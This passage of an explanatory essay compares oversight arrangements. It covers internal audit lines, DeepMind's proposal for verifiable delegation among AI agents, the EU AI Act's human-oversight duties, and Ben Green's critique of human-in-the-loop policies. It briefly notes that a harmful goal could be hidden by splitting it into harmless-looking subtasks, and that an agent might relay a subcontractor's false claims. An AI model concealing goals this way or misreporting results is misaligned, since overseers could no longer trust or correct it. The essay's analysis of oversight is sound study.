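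Some harms go unreported because the people harmed don't know about them. A job applicant doesn't know that faulty software ranked her last, and a hospital patient may not know that a nurse left out a dose. Other people know about a harm but have little to gain by reporting it, like Olken's villagers when gravel was missing from a road. Complaints may also come too late, such as after a gas explosion. People who have time and know the procedure complain more readily, so a lack of complaints from a poor district is weak evidence that nothing is wrong there.

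A checker can combine the two methods by answering complaints and inspecting a random sample of work that nobody has complained about. If the sample reveals as many faults as the complaints do, many faults are going unreported.

### Managers, risk staff and internal auditors

In large companies, several groups usually share the work of checking. In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, published a widely used way to divide this work, called the Three Lines Model. Managers who run the work also manage its risks. Specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine whether these arrangements work. They answer to the board, so they depend less on the people they audit than Gujarat's pollution auditors did under the old rules.

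In the firm with the fifteen files, the manager would search the folder at five o'clock. A compliance officer would require a log of every change to a contract and look into the exceptions each month. Once a year an internal auditor would open the files for some finished jobs and check whether the manager had done the search and whether the log was accurate.

Managers, specialists and auditors give much less protection if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose each group catches 80 percent of the faults that reach it. If the groups work independently, only 0.8 percent of faults get past all three. If the specialists and auditors only read the managers' paperwork, they may miss everything the managers missed, in which case 20 percent get through. For example, none of the three groups would have learned from Boeing's records that the door plug's bolts were missing.

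People may also do less because they expect somebody else to check. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated banks after the financial crisis and a series of scandals, concluded in 2013 that the three-part system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. An inquiry into failures, like an accident report, can't show how often this happens.

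### Splitting work until someone can verify it

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind's design for networks of people and AI agents that pass work to one another, shares the Army's principle that a delegator stays answerable. Under its central rule, "contract-first decomposition", nobody hands over a task without a precise way to verify the result. If a result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

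The order "Make sure the contracts are in order" would become a list of smaller jobs, such as confirming that each file has the right address, both signatures and an end date in the future. If a job has ten parts and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, all ten are right about 60 percent of the time. If a check on each part finds nine errors in ten and someone corrects them, the figure rises to about 95 percent.

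But every part can pass while the whole fails, for instance if two clauses of a contract are each sound but contradict each other. Somebody still has to examine the assembled contract, for the same reason that Saltzer and colleagues wanted a final check on a transferred file. DeepMind's researchers warn that someone could also hide a harmful goal by splitting it into pieces that look harmless to each delegate. They accept that the procedure takes effort, so they would let short, unimportant and predictable tasks skip it.

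An agent that passes part of its work to a subcontractor is still responsible for that part. It gives the subcontractor only the access that part requires, and sends its own delegator a signed statement about the result. The signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true, since the agent may have repeated a subcontractor's false claim without checking it. The design therefore has an outside body certify the agent's monitoring methods.

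A person at the top of a long chain of delegation can't inspect a subcontractor ten levels down. The researchers propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for new authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a company or an insurer would have to cover the liability it accepts.

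In another proposal, the delegate deposits money before starting, and the result counts as a success unless the delegator challenges it within a set period by depositing the same amount. A panel of people or AI agents settles any dispute. This is a form of fire-alarm oversight, in which a review starts only when someone complains, and it has the usual weakness that a delegator who doesn't notice an error won't challenge it.

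Parts of the design already exist. Programmers run automated tests every day, and cryptographers can prove that a program ran correctly without revealing its data. The wider system of recursive splitting, signed statements, firebreaks and panels is only a proposal, which DeepMind's researchers support with arguments rather than test results. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) want to extend the rule about verifiable results to AI agents that serve a person's clients over months. They point out that handing over a file may not finish such a job, because the client may need changes later. They have not yet built the dataset and scoring method for their evaluation.

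### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and border control. An AI agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that changes addresses in contract files normally would not.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

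- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

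Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. An employer that uses a system to rank applicants must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system, which gives them some chance to report problems.

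These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can observe how well they work under enforcement. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under existing safety laws, such as lifts. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

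The table sets these duties beside the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army mission orders | The commander | Before the work, by backbrief, and during it | The subordinate's plan, reports and visits | New direction; the commander stays answerable |
| Directed telescope | A trusted observer or a sensor | During the work, at chosen points | Direct observation | The commander corrects the orders or the reports |
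| Grove's rules | The manager | Early, then as often as the delegate's record on the task requires | Drafts and samples | Cheap correction; looser or tighter checks next time |
| Police patrol | Legislators or inspectors | When they choose | Samples, studies and hearings | Pressure on the agency or a change in the rules |
| Fire alarm | Citizens and groups, then legislators or courts | After somebody notices a problem | The complaint and what it uncovers | A remedy for those who complained |
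| Three Lines Model | Managers, specialists and internal auditors | Daily, regularly and at intervals | The work, the records and audit samples | Repair, challenge or a report to the board |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* (proposal) | Each delegator in the chain | During the work and before payment for each part | Tests, proofs and signed statements | Lost payment, reputation or liability |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | People whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | Its output and behaviour, read with the provider's instructions | Override, suspension or a report to the authorities; fines for breaking the rules |

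Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies what share of a system's errors the overseer has to catch. An employer could therefore appoint a trained overseer who has a working stop button but rarely notices a bad ranking.

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and compared what they expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's advice is, and they both defer to wrong advice and override correct advice.

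Green also argued that such rules can do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person then takes the blame for the algorithm's errors. DeepMind's researchers share this worry and borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose main function in a system is to absorb liability.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require the agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

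In Anthropic's later experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which supports Green's doubts. Article 14's mention of automation bias does little to answer those doubts, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it.

Other replies are stronger. The research on attention shows that people are bad at only some kinds of oversight, such as spotting rare faults in a long stream of routine output. Reviewing a plan before the work starts takes a different kind of judgement, and the volunteers in the flight simulator did well when they had no other task. Article 14 lets a provider design for these differences, for example by giving a person a few doubtful cases and time to study them instead of hundreds of rankings to approve. Human oversight can also be useful without making the system more accurate, because someone the software has rejected may need a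 person who will listen to their explanation and has the power to change the decision.

Some legal scholars and philosophers accept much of Green's evidence but want to improve oversight. Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that the people who oversee AI should themselves work under "institutionalised distrust", with limited terms of office, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, the self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can check whether its overseers meet most of these conditions, for example by planting errors and counting how many an overseer catches. If she rejects only seven of 50 faulty rankings, the employer has very little oversight even with a person in the loop, and Green would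 not let it use the system just because she had signed off.
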